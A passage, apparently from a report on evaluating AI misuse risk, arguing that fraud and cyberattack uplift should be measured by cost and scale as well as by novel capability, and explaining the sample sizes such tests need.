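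That result does not rule out a large increase in fraud. The study tested only text, not cloned voices or video. A model that adds little to each scam could also let one criminal run hundreds of scams at once. Evaluators could measure this by comparing the hours of human work and the money criminals need for each successful fraud, with and without the model.

A test that measures only whether a model can do something new would have given no warning of a recent rise in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen more of these attacks since September. The attackers' AI tools made attacks faster and cheaper, but the NCSC said that the tools offered no new capability and that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness.

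A regulator that limits both expected harm and the chance of an extreme event needs a test for each, and the two tests require different designs. A dozen runs can show that a model is able to take over a hardened network, but measuring a modest change in fraud takes far more data. If 10% of people fall for an ordinary scam message and AI raises that to 12%, an experiment would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
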